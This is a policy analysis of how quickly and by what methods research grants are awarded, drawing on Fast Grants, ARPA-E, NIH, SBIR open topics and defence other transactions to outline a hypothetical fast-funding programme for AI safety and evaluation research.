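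The fund raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants from over 6,000 applications, a success rate of about 4%. Individual grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The 20 reviewers, most of them early in their careers, each worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That comes to four to eight minutes per application. At least three people reviewed each winning application, so reviewers presumably rejected many others at a glance.

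Narrow eligibility rules reduced the risk of this speed. Only scientists who ran their own research programmes and were already working on COVID-19 could apply, so universities had in effect done part of the selection. An AI safety fund that wanted to reach independent researchers and new nonprofits would have to do more of the vetting itself.

Some of the grants clearly produced useful results. A team at Yale showed that saliva tests for COVID-19 could work as well as nasal swabs, and about 356 papers had credited the fund by the time the founders wrote about it. The founders also admit that many grants apparently led to nothing useful and that the fund did not speed up the vaccines.

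Research was sometimes delayed even when funding came quickly. The founders paid for several drug trials, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. AI researchers measuring uplift could face the same problem, since they may need human participants. A fund could ask applicants to seek ethics approval while it reviews their proposals.

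### Why recipients are poor judges of their grants

When the founders surveyed recipients, 81 responded, less than a third of the total. Of those, 64% said their project would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months.

The main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that recipients have to guess what they would have done without the money. They may underestimate their chances of finding another funder, and gratitude or the hope of a second grant could also lead them to overstate the grant's effect. The founders think it quite possible that most recipients would eventually have raised the money elsewhere, and their best guess is that the fund sped up some important work by about six months.

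The survey also left out the thousands of applicants who were turned down. Suppose a fund followed 100 of those who narrowly missed a grant and found that 60 did the project anyway. About 40% of projects near the funding cutoff would then have depended on a grant, regardless of how many recipients believed that theirs did.

Other evaluators have avoided the problem. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council ran a scheme that selected projects from anonymous two-page applications and a presentation. For Technopolis' *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme*, senior academics compared the results with those of standard grants without knowing which were which. This design would work well for AI safety, and UK AISI could already use it on its completed systemic grants.

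A lottery allows an even cleaner comparison. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 to choose among applicants who pass an initial review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treated this lottery as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A trial that small can detect only large effects. It also measures the effect of winning money, not the effect of a shorter review.

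### Programme managers who overrule reviewers

Part of the case for faster funding is that one knowledgeable official can decide sooner than a committee. The best data on such decisions come from the energy department's ARPA-E, which hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. The directors collect outside reviews but don't have to follow them.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, obtained the review scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Directors selected 31% of them, often against the reviewers' advice. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the highest average scores in each programme. Directors were more likely to back a proposal if at least one reviewer rated it highly, or if reviewers described it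 as "creative".

The low scorers did about as well as the others on early signs of progress. The table gives the differences in percentage points, adjusted for programme, type of organisation and award size. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Share of all projects | Difference for low scorers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
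| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Investment, a product or another market step | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

With only 165 projects, the data are compatible with a fairly large loss of quality or an equally large gain. Projects whose lowest single score was poor were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, a statistically significant difference, but Goldstein and Kearney ran enough comparisons that one such result could be chance. They also could not see how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have performed. The paper discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

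ARPA-E's process was not light, either. Outside experts reviewed both the short concept papers and the full proposals, and applicants could answer their criticisms. The study supports letting an expert depart from the scores, but it doesn't show what happens when an agency stops collecting them. Discretion also doesn't guarantee speed, since applicants waited a long time for ARPA-E's small-business awards.

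In an NIH training programme, however, reviewers' recommendations predicted which trainees would have successful research careers better than the discretionary choices of NIH staff did. ARPA-E's directors are specialists who design the programmes they run, so their judgement may be better than that of general administrators. An AI safety fund that relied on staff discretion would need to hire people who could have been reviewers themselves.

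### How well full peer review predicts results

Skipping peer review does little harm if reviewers can't predict which projects will succeed. Most of the evidence concerns NIH, which gives applications a percentile score where lower is better. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 and found that grants with better scores produced more publications, citations and patents. A score ten points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after they adjusted for the applicant's earlier record.

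Fang, Bowen and Casadevall re-analysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

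The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' data, each additional point on the score went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference went with 96 fewer, compared with about 128 citations for the typical grant. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award, so part of that difference may reflect changes in citation habits. Even if the difference is real, it is hard to see in individual grants because citations vary enormously. An agency that funds thousands of grants can still gain from ranking them carefully, but a small AI safety fund choosing between two good proposals learns almost nothing from a slightly better score.

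Both analyses cover only applications that won funding, so they can't show how the rejected ones would have performed. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* explains why this can hide much of the scores' predictive power. It covers 39,337 applications, 17.4% of which won funding. Reviewers may be good at spotting seriously flawed proposals even if they can't rank the strong ones. If so, a fast fund should keep an expert check for serious flaws and spend less time on the final ranking.

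The study closest to AI research avoids part of this problem, because rejected papers can be published elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, followed 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2024. He compared ways of choosing which papers to add if the conference had accepted 10% more. Those with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random selection. Papers that one reviewer had liked much more than the others did no better than random.

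This is a warning for funders that let a single enthusiast decide. Under a "golden ticket", one reviewer can get a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel would reject it, and NSF has proposed trials of this. Fast Grants also looked for projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. But Wang simulated golden tickets from scores, and a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully. He could trace citations for only about 70% of the papers, and he measured average results, whereas golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs.

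Citations are a particularly weak measure of quality in safety research. A flawed benchmark can get thousands of citations if it is easy to run, while a careful paper showing that a popular test doesn't work may get few.

Some review time looks easy to save. Wang describes an experiment in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' scores before it. In another study he cites, adding reviewers beyond the fourth hardly improved predictions of a funding board's decisions. A fast fund could therefore ask three or four experts for independent scores and skip the panel meeting, at least for small grants.

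### The cost of writing proposals

Slow selection also takes up applicants' time. In the Fast Grants survey, 57% of recipients reported spending more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. These were rough estimates from senior scientists, collected by critics of the existing system, so the figure may not apply to researchers in general.

At half an hour each, the 6,000 Fast Grants applications took about 3,000 hours to write, less than two years of one person's work. If each had taken a 40-hour week, the total would have been 240,000 hours, or more than 130 working years, for 260 grants. The real total would have been lower because many people would not have applied, but some of them might have had good ideas.

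Shorter proposals may not change funding decisions much. The Dutch Research Council tested this in a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. A random half of the panellists received each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others received the CV and a one-paragraph summary. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports no detectable difference between the two groups' rankings.

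One explanation is that panellists can recognise a good idea from a single paragraph. Another is that they mostly judged the CV, in which case shorter proposals would not help people without a strong record. A fund could test which is right by repeating the experiment with the CVs hidden. For AI evaluation, it should probably also ask for a few sample test questions, because reviewers would learn more about a proposed benchmark from these than from several pages of background.

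### Lotteries and AI reviewers

Funders have recently tried lotteries to reduce the work of review. Since 2023 the British Academy has used one for its Small Research Grants, partly to reduce assessors' workload. Assessors still read every application, but they no longer rank them. They decide only whether each one is good enough, and the winners are drawn at random from those that pass. More than 2,000 applications have entered the draw for these grants of £10,000, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*.

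A German foundation held a lottery among applicants' summaries of at most 1,500 characters, and only the winners went on to peer review. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that this approach can lower costs and that it raised women's chances of success by almost a quarter. The researchers compared results before and after the change, so something else could have contributed.

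Drawing lots before review saves the most writing, but it eliminates the best ideas as often as the worst. That would be harmful in AI safety, where only a few teams may be able to run a particular kind of test. Drawing lots among proposals that have passed an expert check seems much safer.

AI models could shorten the review. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final panels was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members.

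These results probably understate what AI can do now. The models were small enough to run inside a secure government system, far less capable than today's best, and could read only two sections of each application. Reviewers' scores are also a weak standard because reviewers barely agree with each other, so a better model might score proposals well and still correlate only modestly with them.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest using models to flag the weakest proposals or replace one of several human reviewers. The funder La Caixa already uses models to identify unpromising proposals, which people then quickly check. An AI safety fund should not let a developer's model judge proposals to test that developer's products, because that would add a conflict of interest.

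Stafford (2026) describes a group of funders running further experiments on AI in reviewer selection, partial lotteries, early rejection and distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. The group has committed to sharing its results whatever they are.

### When better selection is worth a nine-month delay

Suppose a longer review raises the share of good projects from 50% to 60% but delays all of them by nine months. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the results lose their value. The example below makes these assumptions:

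- Either review selects ten projects of equal cost and length.
- A good project is worth one unit if it starts without the delay, and a bad one is worth nothing.
- The value of a good result falls by the same percentage every month.
- The longer review costs nothing apart from the delay.

The quick review yields five units. The longer one yields six, multiplied by the share of value left after nine months, so it yields more only if that share is above five-sixths, or 83%. The two break even if value falls by about 2% a month, which halves it every 34 months.

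| Time for the results to lose half their value | Quick review | Longer review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 34 months | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 years | 5.0 | 5.7 |

A test of a particular AI model probably belongs near the top of the table, where the harm from delay far outweighs the benefit of better selection. Statistical methods and mathematical theory belong near the bottom, where the longer review is worthwhile.

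A gain of ten percentage points may be optimistic for proposals that have already passed a basic check. Fang and colleagues calculated that if NIH could fund only half of its well-scored grants and chose them by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of funding. Their 54% figure for pairs of grants implies a chance of roughly 53%. If the longer review raised the share of good projects only from 50% to 53%, it would justify a nine-month delay only for results that took at least about nine years to lose half their value. But the gain could exceed ten points if the quick review missed obvious flaws.

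Assuming that bad projects are worth nothing also unfairly favors the quick review. A faulty safety test can do harm if a developer or government relies on it and releases a dangerous model. Suppose each bad project does half as much harm as a good one does good, and that the harm fades at the same rate as the benefit. The quick review then yields 2.5 units (5 − 2.5), and the longer one yields 4 (6 − 2) before the loss from delay. The longer review is then better if the results take more than about 13 months to lose half their value.

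A fund can reduce this harm without delaying the award. It could pay a second team to check each new test before anyone relies on it, while the original team continues its research.

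## Data on who receives the awards

Quick selection could also change who gets the money. Critics of fast instruments worry that only organisations that already know the system can respond within a few weeks. Supporters claim that light paperwork brings in people who would never write a full government proposal. Each side can cite award data. The Air Force's open topics, which were fast, reached far more newcomers than its conventional ones. But more than half of the defence department's spending through other transaction (OT) agreements went to ten recipients, all consortium managers or very large companies.

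### Counting money, awards or newcomers

How open a programme looks depends on whether one counts firms or awards. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) reports that the department made 21,219 first-stage awards to 5,542 small firms from fiscal year 2012 to 2023. Nearly three-quarters of the firms won only once or twice, and together they received less than a quarter of the awards. The other 1,536 firms received more than 16,000.

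In fiscal year 2019, open topics accounted for 43% of the Air Force's SBIR awards but only 28% of the dollars, according to GAO figures, because each award was smaller. A programme that gives newcomers many small grants and incumbents a few large ones will look more open to newcomers when its supporters count grants than when its critics count dollars.

The share of first-time winners most directly measures whether a programme reaches newcomers, but it depends on how "first-time" is defined. In its 2025 report on SBIR, GAO counted a firm as first-time if it was new to one agency's programme, so a firm with 20 awards from NASA would still count as a first-time winner when it won its first from the Department of Energy.

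### Who receives the money from other transactions

The defence department committed $62.9 billion through prototype and production OTs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. GAO found that ten recipients accounted for about 57% of it.

| Recipients | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Four consortium managers, led by Advanced Technology International | $24.5 billion | 39% |
| Four traditional contractors: Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon | $8.2 billion | 13% |
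| Two nontraditional contractors: Microsoft and AstraZeneca | $3.2 billion | 5% |
| All other recipients | $27.0 billion | 43% |

The 57% figure makes the work look much more concentrated than it is, because the consortium managers pass most of their money on to members. The six companies in the table that are not consortium managers received $11.4 billion directly, or 18% of the total. They may also have received money as consortium members. If they won the same share of the managers' money as of all other money, they would have received about 30% of the total, which is still a lot for six companies.

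The records have improved since June 2022, when the federal contract database added fields for the consortium members that carry out each project. For fiscal years 2023 and 2024, GAO found that 84% of the relevant records named the right members, while the other 395 still listed the consortium's manager. A researcher could now work out how concentrated the money is among the organisations doing the work for most consortium projects.

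Even a perfect figure would be a poor guide to small research projects, because a single purchase can outweigh hundreds of them. The 50 largest production OTs came to about $5.3 billion, or 8% of all OT money. One of them, for an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft adapted for soldiers, had cost the Army about $1.4 billion by April 2025. If the department had also funded 1,400 AI evaluation projects at $1 million each, all by newcomers, together they would have received only as much as Microsoft did under that one agreement.

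### Why "nontraditional" does not mean new

About 94% of the OT money went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional defense contractor took a significant part. That figure counts the whole value of an agreement, even if the nontraditional firm is a subcontractor that supplies one key technology. The department doesn't know how much of the $59 billion involved reached such firms, whether as lead contractors or as subcontractors.

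The nontraditional label also covers established companies. AstraZeneca, one of the world's largest drug companies, qualified when it helped with the government's response to COVID-19. Because OTs are exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, a company can receive billions of dollars through them and still qualify as nontraditional.

Consortium membership figures also make nontraditional contractors' share of the work look larger than it is. GAO collected data on four consortia with a combined 3,759 memberships, of which 83% belonged to nontraditional contractors, but these contractors led only about 50% to 60% of the projects. The other members, including traditional contractors, therefore led roughly three to five times as many projects per member. Some of that gap could be due to members that never submitted a proposal.

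OTs may still attract new firms. A contracting official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, told GAO that the agency's OTs resembled commercial contracts and brought in firms that would not otherwise have worked with it. To test this, the department would need to know how many firms had never held a defence award before. Congress told it to set up a process by December 2025 to track the number and value of OT awards to nontraditional contractors and small businesses. The new data will show how much money reaches these groups, but not how many of the firms are new to defence work, because the nontraditional category will still include companies such as Microsoft.

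### First-time winners under open topics

The best figures on newcomers are for the Air Force's SBIR programme. In its 2022 audit, GAO compared 1,001 companies that won open-topic awards in fiscal years 2018 to 2020 with 771 that won conventional ones in fiscal years 2016 to 2020.

| | Open topics | Conventional topics |
|---|---|---|
| Winners with no earlier federal contract | 43% | 14% |
| Winners receiving their first Air Force SBIR award | 56% | 33% |
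| Average number of earlier federal contracts | about 6 | about 21 |

The first row is especially persuasive because a firm's history with the rest of the government doesn't depend on the age of the Air Force's open topics. A count of first-time winners within the programme is weaker evidence, since any new programme will have many of them.

The comparison leaves out 208 companies that won both kinds of award, and these had much more experience on average. If none of them was new to federal contracting, adding them to both groups would lower the shares with no earlier contract to about 36% and 11%, which is still a large difference.

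Open topics were also much faster than conventional ones when Howell and colleagues studied them. In fiscal years 2019 and 2020, the Air Force took an average of 35 days from the closing date to sign a first-stage open award, compared with 172 days for a conventional one. So a fast programme can bring in newcomers, and speed does not always favour incumbents.

It's much harder to say that speed itself attracted the newcomers, because the Air Force at the same time let firms choose the problem, shortened the proposals, made the awards smaller and consolidated its contracting staff. A start-up with a commercial product might have applied even if the award had taken six months, because it finally had something to offer.

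Newcomers may also have had a lower chance of winning than experienced firms. An early version of the Howell study, which GAO cites, found that 69% of open-topic applicants had no earlier SBIR award from any agency. At least 69% of applicants were therefore new to the Air Force's programme, compared with 56% of winners. This is weak evidence because the two figures cover different years and slightly different groups, but it suggests that open topics helped newcomers mainly by getting them to apply.

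The pattern across the government is similar but weaker. According to GAO's 2024 report, the ten firms with the most open-topic awards won about 3% of all open-topic awards in fiscal year 2022, while the ten firms with the most conventional awards won about 10% of all conventional awards. The health department was an exception, with slightly more awards per firm for open topics than for conventional ones.

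The data on first-time applicants are less consistent. In 2022, officials said the defence department's conventional topics had attracted more first-time applicants than its open ones, perhaps because the conventional topics received twice as many proposals overall. In fiscal year 2023, GAO found that first-time applicants made up a higher percentage of applications for open topics than for conventional ones at the defence and energy departments. Those two departments and the health department also gave a higher percentage of open awards than of conventional awards to first-time winners. GAO reported only the direction of these differences, so the Air Force's percentages remain the best available measure of their size.

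Open topics brought in new firms but did not increase the share of winners owned by women. At the Air Force, women owned 9.6% of the open-topic winners and 12.6% of the conventional ones. By 2023 there was no significant difference across the defence department, while at the health department women-owned firms still did better under conventional topics. Open-topic winners were spread across more postal areas, 927 compared with 645, although they were concentrated around Silicon Valley and Washington.

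AI firms seem to have made good use of the Air Force's open topics. AI and machine learning received 12.8% of second-stage open-topic funding, three times their share of conventional funding.

### Repeat winners and cumulative advantage

In a funding system with cumulative advantage, an early award makes later ones more likely, even among applicants of equal ability. The lock-in effect of conventional Air Force awards is an example. A skewed distribution of awards does not prove cumulative advantage, because some firms apply far more often than others.

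The National Academies call a firm "experienced" if it won more than 50 first-stage awards from any agency in five years. In most years only 10 to 15 such firms won awards from the defence department, but over the whole period such firms received 13% of its first-stage awards. Only an organisation with specialist proposal staff could submit enough proposals to win that many. At the department's usual success rate of about 20%, a firm would have to submit around 255 proposals in five years to win 51 awards, or roughly one a week. Even a firm that succeeded 40% of the time would need to submit one every two weeks.

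At the Air Force, experienced firms' share of first-stage awards fell from 12.7% to 6.4%, and the National Academies closely link the fall to open topics. Part of the fall probably had another cause, because the share fell almost as steeply at the Army, which made few open-topic awards, from 16.7% in 2012 to 9.1% in 2023. The number of firms that met the definition also dropped from 19 to 8 over those years, which would have reduced their share at any agency.

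The report nonetheless defends experienced firms. Until 2018, they turned about 60% of their first-stage awards into second-stage ones, compared with 45% to 50% for other firms, and they were more likely to obtain patents and private investment and to sell to the military. These figures don't contradict the evidence of lock-in, because better firms tend to win more awards, so comparing frequent and occasional winners mixes the effect of the awards with the quality of the firms. Howell and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing firms close to the cutoff for an award.

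A better argument for experienced firms is that they can bring new people into the programme. These firms averaged 44 lead researchers each on their defence awards, and a programme manager told the National Academies that such firms help with proposals and contracting for researchers who might otherwise never apply. Universities do the same for their academics. An award to a large university counts as going to an incumbent even if the lead researcher is a new assistant professor who has never had a grant, so a research fund should record the experience of both the organisation and the lead researcher.

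Rules against repeat winners affect few firms, and they can penalise the wrong ones. According to GAO, only 22 small businesses won 50 or more second-stage awards in fiscal years 2011 to 2020. Coughter describes a Small Business Administration proposal for firms with more than 25 second-stage awards in five years. To stay eligible for new awards, they would have to earn at least a third of their revenue outside the programme, rising to half from 2028. Such a rule makes some sense for companies that are supposed to develop products, but it would be a bad model for AI safety because a good nonprofit may get almost all its income from grants and give its results away.

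### What contractors find difficult

GAO interviewed representatives of 22 randomly chosen SBIR winners, 14 of which had won their first award in 2020 or later. Several liked the freedom of open topics, and some pointed out that they could apply when they had an idea instead of waiting for the right subject. But open topics may be harder for firms with no customer or earlier relationship with an agency, because they have to guess what the agency wants. Many of those interviewed wanted to talk to an official before applying, and a few had tried and got no answer.

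Such contacts can matter a lot in the Air Force's second stage. To get a second award, open-topic winners generally needed a signed memorandum of support from someone in the Air Force who might use their technology. One company complained to GAO that it had trouble getting Air Force staff to respond in time. Some successful companies had benefited more from contacts made through earlier awards or their own marketing than from Air Force events meant to introduce firms to users. Only about 20% of first-stage open-topic winners won a second award.

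An AI safety fund that asks applicants to name a user for their test could create the same obstacle. A former employee of a government testing body would know whom to call, but a newcomer with an equally good idea might not. The fund could introduce researchers to users after the first award, or accept a clear description of the intended user instead of a signature.

*Department of War OTAs through the Eyes of the Contractor* (2026), a study by Janel Wallace for George Mason University's Baroni Center, reports that OT recipients also complain about unpredictable payments, expensive certifications and requests for prototypes that the government does not pay for. All three are harder on a small firm than on a large one that can cover the cost from other work. Many nontraditional contractors do not routinely use the government's standard channels or consortia, so an agency that advertises a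 ten-day call only there will mostly reach firms that already watch those channels.

Wallace argues that the defence department should reassess its reliance on consortia, because industry complains of extra administration and duplication. She also wants more trained agreement officers and clearer routes from prototype to production. These are the opinions of contractors, who have an interest in earlier payments and fewer checks. But GAO's own interviews probably understate the obstacles, because GAO interviewed only firms that had won awards and so left out those that found the process impossible.

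### Short deadlines and short proposals

Much of the disagreement about fast funding comes from confusing short deadlines with quick decisions. A short deadline favours applicants who have already registered, have a budget template and employ someone to write proposals. Small firms must register in a federal database before submitting an SBIR proposal, and the registration lasts a year. Incumbents usually have a valid registration when a call appears, but a newcomer who needs two weeks to register misses a ten-day call.

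A rolling solicitation removes this handicap, because a newcomer can take three months to prepare and still get a decision as quickly as anyone else. Incumbents may then have an advantage only if the budget runs out early in the year. An agency that wants short calls could get a similar benefit by publishing the dates and forms well in advance, even if it keeps the topics secret until each call opens.

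Short proposals also help newcomers, but less than one might expect. In fiscal year 2023 the defence department funded 16% of proposals for open topics and 24% of those for conventional ones. On average, applicants wrote about six open-topic proposals for each award, and about four conventional ones. Open topics therefore took more work per award, unless each proposal took at least a third less work than a conventional one. One company told GAO that it had stopped applying to open topics because it did not have time to write many proposals that the Air Force might overlook.

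Rejected newcomers also need to learn what went wrong. Some firms told GAO that feedback on open-topic proposals was vaguer than feedback on conventional ones. One agency component sent applicants one or two generic sentences for each criterion and offered no further comments on open-topic proposals. Experienced firms can learn more from a rejection because they can compare the rejected proposal with their successful ones.

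Cutting the proposal can make reputation more important if reviewers rely on the CV instead, as they may have done in the Dutch Research Council's experiment. At least one part of the defence department hides firms' names, addresses and past awards from its SBIR evaluators, according to the National Academies. AI safety is a small field, so reviewers will recognise some teams, but a fund could still hide CVs until reviewers have scored the idea.

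The National Academies suggest that complicated contracts may also deter small firms without staff to handle federal reporting, and research institutions that are more used to grants. They were puzzled by how often the defence department reimburses costs on small awards, since reimbursement requires more financial data and audits. A university or nonprofit that studies AI may find a simple grant more accessible than an OT, which is exempt from far more rules but unfamiliar to the institution's administrators.

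Practical help can offset some of these disadvantages. The Department of Energy ran a free service that helped first-time SBIR applicants prepare proposals. In fiscal year 2024, 225 small businesses used it, but the department ended it in 2025. Many of the firms GAO interviewed wanted more support, such as examples of successful proposals and events where they could question technical experts. An AI safety fund could publish a few winning proposals, with the applicants' permission, at almost no cost.

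### Who can get into AI Forge

AI Forge's eligibility rules exclude many newcomers, regardless of how much paperwork the application requires. Independent nonprofits and start-ups do much of the work on AI evaluation, but they cannot lead a project. To join one as partners, they need a university willing to use the one abstract it can submit on their idea.

The programme looks much more open among universities. The 129 institutions that GovSignals lists include MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, but also Dakota State University, the University of North Georgia and Texas Southern University. Stanford and Princeton are not listed. As with the defence consortia, however, joining does not guarantee an award. If the reported budget pays for about 26 projects, at most about one in five of the listed institutions can lead one.

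The limit of one abstract per university could spread awards across institutions but make it harder for newcomers at the largest ones to win. If a university with 20 teams chose one at random, each would have a 5% chance of reaching DARPA's reviewers, while the only team at another university would be certain to reach them.

Universities are unlikely to choose at random. Administrators who can't judge the research may rely on seniority, earlier grants or the size of a lab. A well-known professor also has more influence over colleagues. If a university doesn't choose and submits several abstracts, the organisers evaluate only the first that meets the requirements, which favours teams that can apply quickly. A team with an administrator to get the university's letter of endorsement signed would have a clear advantage over a new lecturer doing it alone.

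Other rules make it easier for newcomers to compete. Researchers can co-lead any number of abstracts, which helps those whose own university picks another team but could also let a few famous people appear on many. Teams can pitch online, so they can avoid travel costs, which the programme does not cover before the award. A university can apply while it is still setting up the required computer security, so it does not have to pay for a complete system before it knows whether it will win.

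Neither these rules nor a list of winners can show whether AI Forge will favour established researchers in practice. Suppose early-career researchers lead 20% of the winning teams. The council funded them at the same rate as other applicants if they also led 20% of the abstracts, but at less than half the rate if they led 40%. Even the abstracts would be misleading if universities had already turned away most of their early-career teams. DARPA could find out by asking each university how many teams had wanted to apply, and how many of those teams were led by someone who had never held a federal grant.

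## Proposals for a fast AI safety and evaluation fund

Most American proposals from 2026 for more public spending on AI safety would enlarge CAISI. Few would create a fund for outside researchers, and they contain little about how quickly anyone should receive an award.

### What the proposals would pay for

The most detailed costing comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the White House's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The estimate starts with staff costs, at about $350,000 per technical employee including overheads, then adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Contracts and grants would therefore get about $7 million of the $84 million, or $2 million of the $26 million.

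The costing also assumes that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". That is hard to reconcile with how quickly METR's own tests became too easy. If CAISI needs a steady supply of new tests, it will probably need more outside help than the costing allows for.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, America First Policy Institute, March 2026) recommends $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, without setting aside a share for outside research. The president's fiscal year 2027 budget request is much closer to the minimal version. The Institute for Progress reports that the request includes $27 million for CAISI, $16 million of it to expand work such as rapid testing of leading models and evaluations of Chinese ones. But the same budget would cut $993 million from NIST, CAISI's parent, according to Government Executive (2026).

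The House Science Committee advanced a bill on 25 June that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). This appears to be the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise $20 million, according to Transformer. Some members wanted closer to the $100 million in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

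Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of new AI legislation is still unclear.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory at the Commerce Department. The laboratory would add to the government's own capacity instead of creating a grant fund.

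### Grants, prizes and wider OT powers

A few proposals would send money to outside teams. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended a public-private consortium for AI verification, which means checking how other companies or countries use their computing power. CAISI would lead the consortium jointly with industry. It would make direct grants to technical teams and run two kinds of prize competition:

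- *Small prizes* would pay whoever solved a well-specified problem, such as working out from a data centre's power use what kind of job it is running.
- *A grand challenge* would give selected teams research budgets and small computing clusters. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use the clusters, and could win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others.

The institute also wants DARPA to build working prototypes of verification technology and NSF to fund the underlying science. None of its 23 recommendations is about how quickly to make the awards.

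The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which four senators from both parties introduced in February 2026, relies mainly on prizes. It would let the White House science office set up "grand challenges" on topics that could include interpretability, control and protection against misuse. The Commerce Department and NSF could also use "other research and development investments", which presumably include grants. But the grand-challenge section makes these challenges optional and specifies no funding amount. It would also require all the research to take place in the United States.

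The bill's most useful provision for this subject may be its requirement that GAO study whether federal prizes had sped up the development of a technology, and whether an ordinary grant or contract would have produced something similar.

Two other papers propose wider use of other transactions (OTs), but for buying products, not for AI safety research. Salvador and colleagues propose extending OT authority across the government so that agencies could buy commercial AI tools faster. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, a paper by Kwastel and Murphy (2026) for MITRE, proposes letting the defence department use OTs for finished commercial products that need no research or prototype.

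Kwastel and Murphy also recommend that the department repeal an old regulation, and this could matter more. The regulation describes prototype OTs as being for weapons and weapons systems, a narrower purpose than the statute allows. In a 2025 case, a judge suggested in a footnote that a losing bidder might have used it to challenge an Army OT for business software. A losing applicant could try the same argument against an OT for an AI evaluation tool, so repeal would make such awards safer from legal challenge.

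### An illustration: $20 million in monthly rounds

None of these texts describes in detail how a fast evaluation fund would work. The programme below is a hypothetical example with assumed dates and costs. An agency would publish one broad agency announcement (BAA), keep it open for a year and accept two-page white papers throughout. It would make decisions every month and give 12-month awards.

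| Step in the first round | Date | Days after the white-paper deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes its notice | 1 March 2027 | −45 |
| The full announcement appears, with a model agreement | 16 March | −30 |
| White papers are due | 15 April | 0 |
| The agency invites full proposals and rejects the rest | 30 April | 15 |
| Full proposals are due, at up to eight pages plus a budget | 21 May | 36 |
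| The agency chooses the winners | 11 June | 57 |
| Both sides sign | 14 July | 90 |
| The first payment arrives | 13 August | 120 |
| The work ends | 13 July 2028 | 455 |

A new round would start on the 15th of every month. The first applicants would wait 135 days from the notice to a signature. Later applicants would wait about 105 days on average after finishing their white paper, including about half a month for the next deadline.

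The money could divide up like this:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 40 at an average of $400,000 | $16.0 million |
| Staff | 6 at $350,000, the Institute for Progress's figure | $2.1 million |
| Independent checks of the results | 40 at $40,000 | $1.6 million |
| Outside reviewers | 1,080 hours at $250 | $0.3 million |

The six staff would be three technical programme managers, two contracting or grants officers and an administrator. If 600 white papers arrived over the year, or 50 a month, and two of the three managers spent 20 minutes each on every paper, reviewing them would take about 33 staff hours a month. The managers would invite ten teams a month to write full proposals and fund three or four. One in 15 white papers would lead to an award, close to the rate in the two UK AISI competitions with published figures.

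Three outside experts would each spend three hours on a full proposal. At 120 full proposals a year, the fund would need 360 reviews, which 30 people could do at one a month each. A pool of 60 would allow for refusals and conflicts of interest. Critics of this kind of fund object that there are too few qualified reviewers, but UK AISI recruited far more than 60 for its much smaller systemic programme.

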